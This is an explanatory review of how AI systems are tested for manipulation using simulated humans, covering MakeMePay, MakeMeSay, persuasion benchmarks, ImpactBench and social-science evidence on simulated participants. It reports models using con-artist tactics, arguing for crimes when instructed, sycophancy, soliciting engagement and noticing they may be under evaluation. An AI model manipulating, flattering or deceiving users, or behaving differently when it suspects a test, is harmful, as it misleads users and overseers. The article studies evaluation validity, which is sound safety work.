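# When simulated humans can be trusted to test AI systems for manipulation

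## How AI systems are tested for manipulation on simulated people

In safety tests for manipulation that use simulated people, an AI system talks to a second AI system that plays a human. The second system is usually a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it follows written instructions (a prompt) about whom to play. These tests are cheap and fast and put nobody at risk, and AI companies have reported results from them in the safety documents for new models since at least 2024. Because no people take part, how well the tests show whether a system manipulates people depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one in the respects the test relies on.

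One example is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which two language models hold a conversation. One is told to act as a successful con artist and manipulate the other into making a payment. The other plays the mark, and is told that it has just received $100 and should use the money rationally. In the safety report for its model GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the con artist's role, kept an older model, GPT-4o, as the mark, and ran 1,000 conversations for each comparison. It measured how often the mark paid anything and how much of the available $100,000 the con artist collected.

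Every test of this kind has the same roles as this game. GPT-4.5 is the AI under test, the system being examined for manipulative behaviour or effects. GPT-4o is the simulated person, a program that plays a human user or study participant. A judge turns the transcript into a score, called the outcome measure. In MakeMePay, the judge has to do little more than record whether the simulated person paid, but most newer tests use another language model to judge the conversation. Someone then uses the outcome measure to make a decision. In this case, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviewed the results and rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" risk for persuasion. The persuasion chapter of the report lists two tests, and the target in both was a language model.

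The choice of outcome measure can decide which system looks worse. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model in the comparison, but OpenAI's deep research agent collected the most money, 21% of the total. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that GPT-4.5 had settled on asking for very small sums, such as $2 or $3, which the mark often paid.

### Persuasion, manipulation and preference shift

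Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines the person's capacity to reason. The study builds on an earlier taxonomy by some of the same researchers. Rational persuasion, in this account, offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information, which keeps the person from weighing the reasons properly. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion is not, because it removes options instead of distorting the choice among them.

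MakeMePay's instructions push the AI under test towards manipulation, but its payment count does not separate manipulation from honest persuasion. A con artist that earns $3 by accurately describing a good cause gets the same score as one that earns $3 by inventing a sick child. Akbulut and colleagues faced the same difficulty with human participants. They called their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulative ones.

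The same researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, because manipulation fails to respect a person's ability to decide, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and the new belief or action goes against the person's own interest. The measure for process harm is propensity, which is how often the AI under test uses manipulative tactics. Testers can measure it from the AI's side of the transcript. The measure for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Measuring it requires a subject whose beliefs or actions can change. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 human participants, so testers cannot reliably use it as a substitute for efficacy, which is harder to measure.

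A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than what they believe, caused by interacting with a system. For example, someone might start using a companion chatbot on occasional evenings and, after some months, prefer talking to it over seeing friends. This can happen without the chatbot saying anything false. Such shifts probably take many conversations, but MakeMePay and the other tests below each score a single conversation.

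### Agent-based models and their standards of validity

Social scientists simulated people long before language models existed. Their main tool is the agent-based model, which simulates many individuals, each following its own rules, to produce group outcomes. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from around 1970, households sit on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods form even when every household would be content in a mixed one. This shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city, because discrimination by landlords or differences in income could produce much the same pattern. Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms fit the same data equally well. With enough adjustable settings, a modeller can also make a wrong model fit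 the data.

Builders of agent-based models therefore needed standards for deciding when to trust a simulation, and three of these apply directly to simulated people. Calibration means choosing the adjustable settings so that the output matches human data. Pattern-oriented validation requires the simulator to reproduce several independent observed patterns at once, which is much less likely to happen by accident than matching one. Docking tests whether two separately built simulators give equivalent results on the same question. The worry about Schelling's households also applies to a language model that plays the target of manipulation. Its replies may look human but come from a process that has little in common with human judgement, so they may stop resembling human replies in situations nobody has checked.

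Three more general terms help locate such failures. A test has construct validity if its score measures what it is meant to measure, so that a payment in MakeMePay indicates manipulation. It has internal validity if a difference in scores comes from the supposed cause, such as the con artist's tactics, and not from something else, such as a mark that would have paid anyone who asked. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people in other settings.

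### Elicitation use and measurement use

Simulated people serve two purposes in manipulation testing, and the purposes make very different demands on them.

In elicitation use, the simulated person only draws out behaviour from the AI under test. For example, a simulated user might write that it feels lonely and that only the chatbot listens, and the tester checks whether the chatbot encourages the dependence. The chatbot's reply is real behaviour by the real system, so the simulated user only has to be realistic enough to provoke what a human would have provoked. It can fail by being recognisable as a test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that, in automated audits that place xAI's models in constructed scenarios, the model remarked that it might be under evaluation at a rate of 9%. xAI adds that the model may also notice without saying so.

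When simulated people are used for measurement, their change of mind is the estimate of the effect on humans. The result therefore depends on every trait that affects how easily they give in, such as how suspicious or stubborn they are and how much they care about what is at stake. For example, a simulated person with an imaginary $100 doesn't need it for rent, as a real person might.

Poor simulation also affects the two kinds of test differently. If an elicitation test shows an AI system using a manipulative tactic, the system is capable of that tactic under that provocation, however crude the simulated user was. The main danger is that a poor simulation will fail to provoke manipulative behaviour, so the test will miss it. A measurement test can err in either direction, and the transcript doesn't show which. A gullible simulated person makes the system look more dangerous than it is, and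 an unusually stubborn one makes it look safer.

The table sorts five published tests accordingly.

| Test | Who plays the person | Source of the score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o, as a mark with $100 | Payments by the mark | Measurement |
| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o or Grok 3 Mini, as an unsuspecting partner | A codeword that the partner utters | Measurement |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework tests | A fixed model "voter" | Change in the voter's stance or vote | Measurement |
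| Attempt-to-Persuade Eval | GPT-4o, as someone who doubts a claim | Attempts to persuade by the AI under test | Elicitation |
| ImpactBench | A model that plays a teenager or an adult | Behaviour of the AI under test | Elicitation |

### Tests that score the simulated person

How much a mark gives away depends heavily on its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a version of OpenAI's test called *Make Me Pay*, which runs on the institute's own testing software and includes three sets of instructions for the mark. The default mark is told to be cautious and rational about money but not overly suspicious. A "guarded" mark is warned that the other person will try to deceive it and told to give nothing away for any reason. A "generous" mark has the philanthropic goal of giving the money away as soon as possible. Real people also vary in these ways, but nobody has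 established what mix of the three marks would represent them, so a donation rate measured with one set of instructions applies only to those instructions.

MakeMeSay, the other test in OpenAI's persuasion chapter, is a word game. The manipulator receives a codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", and has to get its conversation partner to say it without saying it first. The partner, a model that simulates a human, isn't told about the game until afterwards, when it tries to guess the codeword. The manipulator wins only if the partner has said the codeword and cannot identify it. OpenAI ran 32 conversations per codeword with GPT-4o as the partner. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. The deep research agent had extracted the most money in MakeMePay, where GPT-4o was also the target, but it ranked near the bottom in MakeMeSay. It won 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did as the manipulator.

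The UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay* is also a rebuilt version. Its reference points are the win rates OpenAI published, 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1. A rerun of 20 conversations with GPT-4o gave 35%, which suggests that the software reproduces the original game. The result doesn't show how people would do in place of the simulated partner.

OpenAI soon moved away from this approach. In the GPT-4.5 report, from February 2025, it wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess real-world persuasion risk, which also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game includes. Seven weeks later, the company dropped persuasion from the rules that tie its releases to test results. The revised *Preparedness Framework*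 (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned persuasion to the company's behaviour rules for models, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, later used MakeMeSay with a different partner, a version of Grok 3 Mini that answers without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a win rate of 13% for Grok 4 and 0% for Grok 4.1. In April 2026, Grok 4.20 had a win rate of 8%. Both times, xAI concluded that the new model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, and in 2026 it cited as a reason that MakeMeSay is "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark".

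The reasoning is that a system which fails an easy test will fail harder ones. This holds only if steering someone towards a codeword is a simpler form of the skill that changes people's minds, and it may well be a separate skill. A system could be clumsy at word games and very good at flattery. The Grok 4.1 card gives grounds for suspicion. The model's MakeMeSay score fell to zero, but its rate of sycophancy, defined as adopting a user's mistaken suggestion against its own knowledge, rose from 7% to 19%, and xAI lists sycophancy under the heading "manipulation". The two companies used different partners, so Grok's 8% can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 72%. xAI's card for the later Grok 4.6 lists safety domains from cyber and biology to mental health and "behaviors", but has no separate entry for manipulation.

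The most recent large set of measurement tests comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten newly released models each argue with the same model playing a voter. An attitude-reversal test measured how far the voter's opinion moved towards the target position and counted any movement towards it as a success. The ten models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations under this lenient rule. In a voting test, where they had to manipulate the voter's decision, they succeeded in 65% to 94%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten in the attitude test and the highest in the voting test.

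Liu and colleagues conclude that current reasoning models persuade much better than earlier ones and that this exposes critical safety risks. They count a significant shift in "human or model opinions" as a sign of both persuasion and manipulation, so their definition already assumes that results from model voters apply to people. But they also argue that the high scores could come from a "compliance-obedience bias" in language models, which are rewarded in training for pleasing users and mostly know a single persona, the helpful assistant. If they are right, a success rate of 99% partly measures how agreeable the model voters are.

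An experiment in the same report supports this reading. To make models harder to persuade, Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people of different personalities resist persuasion. They tested the models against the same eight persuaders before and after training. The average opinion shift fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points in the smaller model and from 3.29 to 1.68 in the larger. Training the listener also changed the ranking of the persuaders. Against the larger model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first before training and seventh after, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from sixth to first. This result counts against a common defence of measurement use, that the ranking of systems still holds even though the absolute numbers may be off.

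### What MakeMePay says about humans

The standard objection to MakeMePay is that it shows one language model talking another into a payment, but readers take it to show how well the model manipulates people. TechCrunch, for instance, cited the test as evidence that o1 was about 20% more manipulative than GPT-4o, without mentioning that the victims were language models.

OpenAI describes the test more narrowly than that. It says that MakeMePay measures manipulative capabilities "in the context of one model persuading the other to make a payment", and asks how effective models are at manipulating GPT-4o in a simulated game. This is literally correct. But OpenAI reports the result in a chapter on persuasion, which it defines as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs or to act, and uses it as evidence for a risk rating. In that rating, OpenAI generalises from GPT-4o to people,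 but the report contains no comparison with human marks to support this. The UK AI Security Institute's page summarises the test as an evaluation of AI models' susceptibility to social engineering, which would be a property of the mark, but then names the con artist as the model under evaluation.

Persuasion researchers have raised this objection more generally. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) list MakeMePay and MakeMeSay among the tests that assume language models adequately model human cognition. They call this assumption widely disputed and add that the scenarios are often narrow and artificial. Akbulut and colleagues argue that successful manipulation is by nature an event between two parties and occurs only if a human changes their view, which would mean that a test with a simulated user can be no better than its simulation.

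Tactics that work on GPT-4o may also work on people, since language models learned from human writing. Experiments can check this, but until someone has done so for a given game, the payment rate is evidence only about the two models that played it.

### Tests that score the AI under test

Kowal and colleagues responded to these doubts by scoring a model's attempts to persuade instead of the listener's change of mind. Their Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI with several universities, measures how often a model makes such attempts when instructed to argue for a harmful claim. It contains 600 claims in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial positions, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and incitements to acts that nearly everyone regards as harmful, such as murder or human trafficking. GPT-4o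 plays a person whose belief in the claim starts between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. The AI under test argues with this person for three rounds, and a second instance of GPT-4o marks each of its messages as an attempt to persuade or not. The software can also track the simulated person's belief, but the researchers did not use this feature in any reported experiment.

The simulation doesn't have to do much in this design, because the main results come from the first round, when the simulated person has made only an opening statement, typically a polite expression of disagreement. The test would be hard to run with real people, since no ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot tries to talk volunteers into terrorism.

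In the 2025 results, every model always argued for the harmless claims. On the plainly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro in around 30. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help directly with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards stopped it from helping with a crime but largely didn't stop it from persuading someone else to commit one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to remove its safeguards. Its refusal rates on the harmful topics dropped from 10–40% to 0–3%.

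The judge matters more than the simulated person in a test like this. Kowal and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three human raters, and it agreed with the majority on 84% of messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66. The judge could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was. When the researchers told a model how hard to push, the judge identified the level correctly 86% of the time on a two-point scale, 58% on a three-point scale and 2% on a hundred-point scale. The published scores therefore record only whether an attempt took place.

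*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 10 February 2026, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade on the plainly harmful claims. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers deleted two sentences from the prompt, one presenting the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% when the model ran with little reasoning and about 25% when it reasoned at length. Even at the lowest of these rates, the model did not reliably refuse such requests, though none of the figures measures how often it complies in ordinary use.

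The test also counts any attempt to persuade, whether fair or manipulative, and it counts attempts that the model makes when instructed to. This is good evidence about misuse, where someone such as a recruiter or a fraudster instructs the model, but much weaker evidence about whether a system manipulates its own users unprompted. The researchers acknowledge a version of this limit for the claims about human control, where the feared behaviour would be covert.

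*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, comes closer to testing unprompted behaviour. It combines 809 metrics from 26 existing or newly contributed benchmarks. Each metric covers one observable behaviour, classed as beneficial or harmful. Many are unrelated to manipulation, but some cover behaviours such as soliciting continued engagement and making value judgements on the user's behalf. For each metric, a model writes three situations, each with one version for a teenage user and one for an adult. This gives 4,854 scenarios, or 48,540 conversations across the ten models tested. The simulated user has a hidden goal intended to bring out the failure and raises certain points at fixed turns, so that each model faces the same critical moments. A judge model then assesses whether the behaviour occurred.

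The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They differed far more in avoiding harm (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in being helpful (15.9). In emotionally oriented conversations, they avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. Some failures took several turns to develop. One model gave a balanced framework for deciding about a job offer, then told the simulated user to turn the offer down when pressed for a definite answer. A test with a single question and answer would have recorded only the balanced framework.

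The checks on ImpactBench suit its use for eliciting failures. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that experts rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as realistic and found that 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the AI under test. An outside panel's majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. The panel's members agreed much less well among themselves, and on some metrics hardly more than by chance, which suggests that part of the difficulty is defining the behaviours. A conversation that an expert finds realistic may also differ from what users actually write, and few users have a hidden goal of making the system fail.

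The lab states that its scores describe behaviour under stress tests and do not estimate how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users. A model can pass a metric for supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. The lab uses bolder language for the one-page "AI Nutrition Label" it offers to parents and teachers, describing it as a summary of the negative impacts each model avoids and the positive impacts it promotes.

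## How closely simulated participants match real ones in surveys and experiments

Measurement tests work only if the simulated person reacts as a human would. Most of the evidence on whether language models can do this comes from social science, where researchers give the same survey or experiment to models and to people and compare the answers. These studies should be easier to simulate than a manipulative conversation, because participants usually read a short text and answer a few questions about it.

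### How researchers build a simulated participant

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 52-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, shows it the question and records the reply. Repeating this with many profiles, in the same proportions as the population, produces a simulated sample. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, warn that models respond to more than the literal meaning of such prompts. For example, mentioning a person's race may steer the model towards the way blog posts discuss race, or towards the answer the researcher seems to want.

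A digital twin imitates one person, using a prompt that contains what that person has said before. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. For each participant, the researchers then gave a model the transcript, the person's answers to other surveys, or both, and told it to answer new questions as that person.

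Researchers can also fine-tune a model on records of human answers. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, the model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning.

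### Predicting the results of experiments

In a typical experiment, one group reads a message and another reads a different message or none. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. A test of whether a chatbot changes minds works the same way, with a conversation instead of a message.

In the largest test of predicted effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as members of such samples and predicted each effect by comparing its answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large Language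 Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also adds 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real size, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

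Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, checked whether published studies would have reached the same conclusions with simulated participants. They used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to rerun 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals, in which participants read about an invented situation and say how they would respond. In the 2025 version of the study, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects (overall differences between conditions) and 46% to 63% of interaction effects, where the size of the difference depends on another factor. For example, a warning might work on new employees but not on experienced ones.

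When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. A manipulation test with the same flaw would usually show a chatbot changing minds even when it doesn't. Cui and colleagues point out that some of the original studies may have missed a real effect because human answers are noisy. Li Ning, who led the project, gives another explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. Researchers may call a model hundreds of times, but it remains essentially the same respondent, so answers within each group vary too little and small differences between groups look significant.

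*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 76% of main effects from published media research (84 of 111), but only 27% of interaction effects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which observe what people do in real settings.

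These rates are less reassuring when compared with the results of repeating studies on real people. A project by 292 researchers repeated 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences and confirmed only about half of the findings, often with weaker effects, according to Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*. The studies differ from those that Cui and colleagues rebuilt, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a faithful simulation of people should fail to reproduce many published findings, because repeat studies with real people also fail to. The models may succeed partly because they have learned what researchers tend to report.

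### Digital twins of particular people

In results first published in 2024, Park and colleagues reported that their simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. This comparison allows for people's inconsistency. Toubia and colleagues used a similar measure in 2025 for digital twins of 2,058 people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the twins' result as 88% for answers to behavioural economics experiments.

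Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives its accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The last column divides each figure by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the predicted answers | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
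| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller fine-tuned model with the same information | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on this survey, so a score of 85% or 88% on this kind of scale is less impressive than it sounds. The demographic prompt, the method behind most simulated samples, barely improves on that baseline. The twins do reflect something about the individual, and much of this requires only a small part of the interview. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

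The twins did worse when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games for real payments, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic prompts, 0.29 for the best-informed twins, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players acted more like the self-interested people economic theory assumes than the real players did, even when the simulations were based on two-hour interviews. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people profess but not how they act on them when incentives change. MakeMePay also measures a decision about money, and the model playing its mark was not given an interview.

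Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that simulated people often resemble a generic respondent more than the individual they represent. Park and colleagues confirmed this for simulations prompted with demographic information, whose answers matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and those of the actual person 61% of the time. Interview and survey data made the simulations more like the individual, with matches of 64% and 73% respectively. However, a September 2026 news article, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), reported on a new study in which digital twins did not yet replicate their originals' views.

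### Errors that recur, and their effect on manipulation tests

Simulated effects are usually too large. They were about twice the human size in Hewitt and colleagues' study and two to three times the human size in Cui and colleagues'. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. The median overstatement was a factor of 8.2 for demographic prompts and 4.9 for the best-informed twins. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them, so too little spread inflates *d* even when the difference is right. Answers from demographic prompts had 70% of the human spread on the General Social Survey. The same shortfall in the experiments would inflate *d* by a factor of only 1.4, so the simulated people probably also overreacted to what they read.

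The factors above range from 2 to 8, so testers can't correct for the exaggeration by dividing every result by the same number. Division also can't correct a result that should have been zero. In one of the five experiments, the human participants hardly reacted (*d* = 0.04), but the demographic simulations showed a significant effect in the same direction (0.23), and twins built from survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction (−0.16).

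Sycophancy, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory suspected in its model voters, is one likely reason simulated participants are more easily persuaded than real people. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people and, unlike people, followed a bare instruction to trust the other player.

Simulated participants also vary too little, which is a problem even when their average is right. In the 11–20 game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always pick 19 or 20, while people's choices span the whole range, with a median of 17. In tests for manipulation, the people at the extremes matter most, because a chatbot can seriously harm a few people while leaving nearly everyone else unaffected. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve and a system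 seriously harms anyone more than two standard deviations above the average, which is about 23 people in 1,000. If simulated people had the right average but only 70% of the human spread, 2 in 1,000 would cross that line. With 87% of the spread, the figure for Park and colleagues' best-informed twins on the survey, 11 would. A safety test could therefore miss most of the victims despite matching the human average.

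Newer models do not necessarily show less of this compression. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o showed little of it when prompted with demographics, so results for one model may not hold for its successor.

Simulated members of a group also tend towards caricature. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, models' answers about what it is like to have a certain identity were closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. In another, models were less consistent when they played people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a conservative who favours immigration. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 with demographic prompts and 0.38 with the best-informed twins. An AI system that tailors its arguments to stereotypes would therefore look more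 effective in simulation than it is, because simulated conservatives fit the stereotype better than real ones do.

On sensitive topics, simulations can understate effects rather than exaggerate them. Cui and colleagues' replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% when a study involved topics such as race and gender. According to Tsinghua University, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. Chen and colleagues also found field experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas harder to predict. If a simulated voter always returned to the socially acceptable opinion, a skilled propagandist would look harmless. Testers therefore can't treat a simulated result as the worst case.

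### When the simulated person changes with the treatment

Comparing two AI systems can also be misleading, even when each conversation looks realistic, because the same persona prompt can in effect produce a different person for each system. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that a short persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and that a model fills the gaps from whatever appears in the conversation. Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may continue as though he were a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

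In a real trial, the average reaction to version *a* of a system is the sum, over every kind of person *x*, of *P(x)* × *R(a, x)*, where *P(x)* is that kind's share of the population and *R(a, x)* is how such people react to version *a*. Random assignment keeps *P(x)* the same for both versions, so any difference comes from the reactions. In a simulated trial, the share becomes *P(x | a)*, which depends on the version, so a difference can come from the mix of people or from their reactions. For example, a chatbot that opens with talk of miracle cures may lead the simulation to produce someone who already believes in them, and the tester would then mistake that belief for the result of persuasion.

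Lin and colleagues detect this by asking the simulated person about traits that no conversation could alter, such as race. They add up the absolute differences between the two versions in how often each answer occurs and halve the total, which gives 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Chance alone produces a value somewhat above 0. They found evidence of such shifts in several major model families. Adding relevant details to the persona reduced the bias substantially, while less relevant details sometimes helped and sometimes made it worse. A digital twin leaves fewer details for the model to fill in, which may be one reason twins exaggerate effects less.

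### Memorised studies

A language model may reproduce the result of a famous psychology experiment because its training data included that result. Hullman and colleagues draw on a review by Anthis and colleagues of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared predictions with human answers on scenarios that were new to the model. In that study, the correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain all of the model's success.

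Rotem Monsa of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from a psychiatric manual and one from an astrology textbook. Feng (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that the model predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions before 600 people filled in the questionnaires.

Other experiments suggest that simulated participants match real ones in large part because the model recognizes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes 41,904 trials based on classic psychology experiments. Some of the well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and a single sentence of persona description could erase or reverse an effect. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports tests in which small changes of wording greatly altered the meaning of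 a question. The models' answers to the reworded questions diverged notably from people's, even for Centaur, a model trained to respond as people do.

Both problems matter for testing manipulation. A persuader often relies on small changes in wording, such as calling a fee a "refundable deposit", and a simulated person that misses the difference can't show whether the trick works. Safety tests are also meant to find out how a system nobody has used yet will affect people. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from comparisons that use new scenarios, which are only a small part of the total.

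### The case for simulation and the case against substitution

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these faults. They argue that researchers have tried only a fraction of the available remedies, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Simulated people cost little, and researchers can use them to study large policy changes or conditions that no longer exist. In July 2025, Stanford University quoted Anthis as saying that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

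The 2026 results partly support this. Across eight distortions, including exaggerated effects and narrow spread, Park and colleagues' best-informed twins closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between simulations prompted with demographics and real people. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the same kind of data raised the median to 69.3%. But no distortion disappeared, and the excessive rationality in economic games did not shrink.

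Simulations are most useful for sorting through many options. Hewitt and colleagues examined their use for pilot tests and for choosing between interventions. They also examined how GPT-4 could be misused to pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. Safety testers could use the same ability to decide which of a hundred suspicious messages to study with human volunteers.

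Hullman and colleagues object to a practice they call "validate-then-simulate". After a study shows that models resemble people in one setting, many researchers treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting where nobody has human data. For example, they might assume that a model that plays trust games as people do can stand in for people in research on trust generally. This inference often works for humans, because a person who understands a concept in one task usually understands it in the next. But a model can define a concept correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation can leave out what influenced the answer.

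Better prompts and fine-tuning can bring simulated answers closer to human ones, but Hullman and colleagues argue that neither guarantees accurate estimates of effects. Even small errors can distort an estimated effect if they are larger in one condition than in the other, and researchers can't rule this out without human data from the new setting. Statistical methods can correct for such errors once researchers have data from a sample of real people.

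Hullman and colleagues also see limits to using simulation for screening. Effects in social science are often small, so a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. In one set of simulated experiments, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Still, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for exploratory work, and Hullman and colleagues object mainly to its use as final evidence. A measured persuasion rate in a safety report counts as final evidence when a company uses it to justify a release.

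### Average answers and changed minds

Predicting a group's average answer is much easier than predicting who will change their mind. General knowledge of a population is often enough to predict the average, because overestimates for some people cancel underestimates for others. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models had smaller errors than any twin because they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

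To predict whether a conversation will change someone's mind, a simulator has to predict both what that person would answer after the conversation and what they would answer without it. Real data never contain both answers for the same person at the same moment. Ordinary accuracy scores also reveal little about this ability. Suppose 100 people talk to a manipulative chatbot and 5 of them then adopt a false belief. A simulator that just repeats everyone's original opinion would get 95 of the 100 final answers right, but its predictions would show no effect from the chatbot.

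Real people's opinions also change when nobody tries to persuade them. In Park and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of participants' answers were different two weeks later. A simulator has to separate the few changes that a conversation caused from those that would have happened anyway.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares how accurately simulations predict people's individual answers and how accurately they predict the effects of messages, using experiments on climate change messages. In one dataset, a prompting method ranked third for predicting individual answers, which it missed by almost 30 points on a 100-point scale. The same method ranked first for predicting the effects of the messages, with an average error of 4.3 points. A simulator chosen for its realistic answers could therefore be the wrong one for measuring persuasion.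 Even the lowest error in that comparison, 4.3 points, is enough to hide a small effect.

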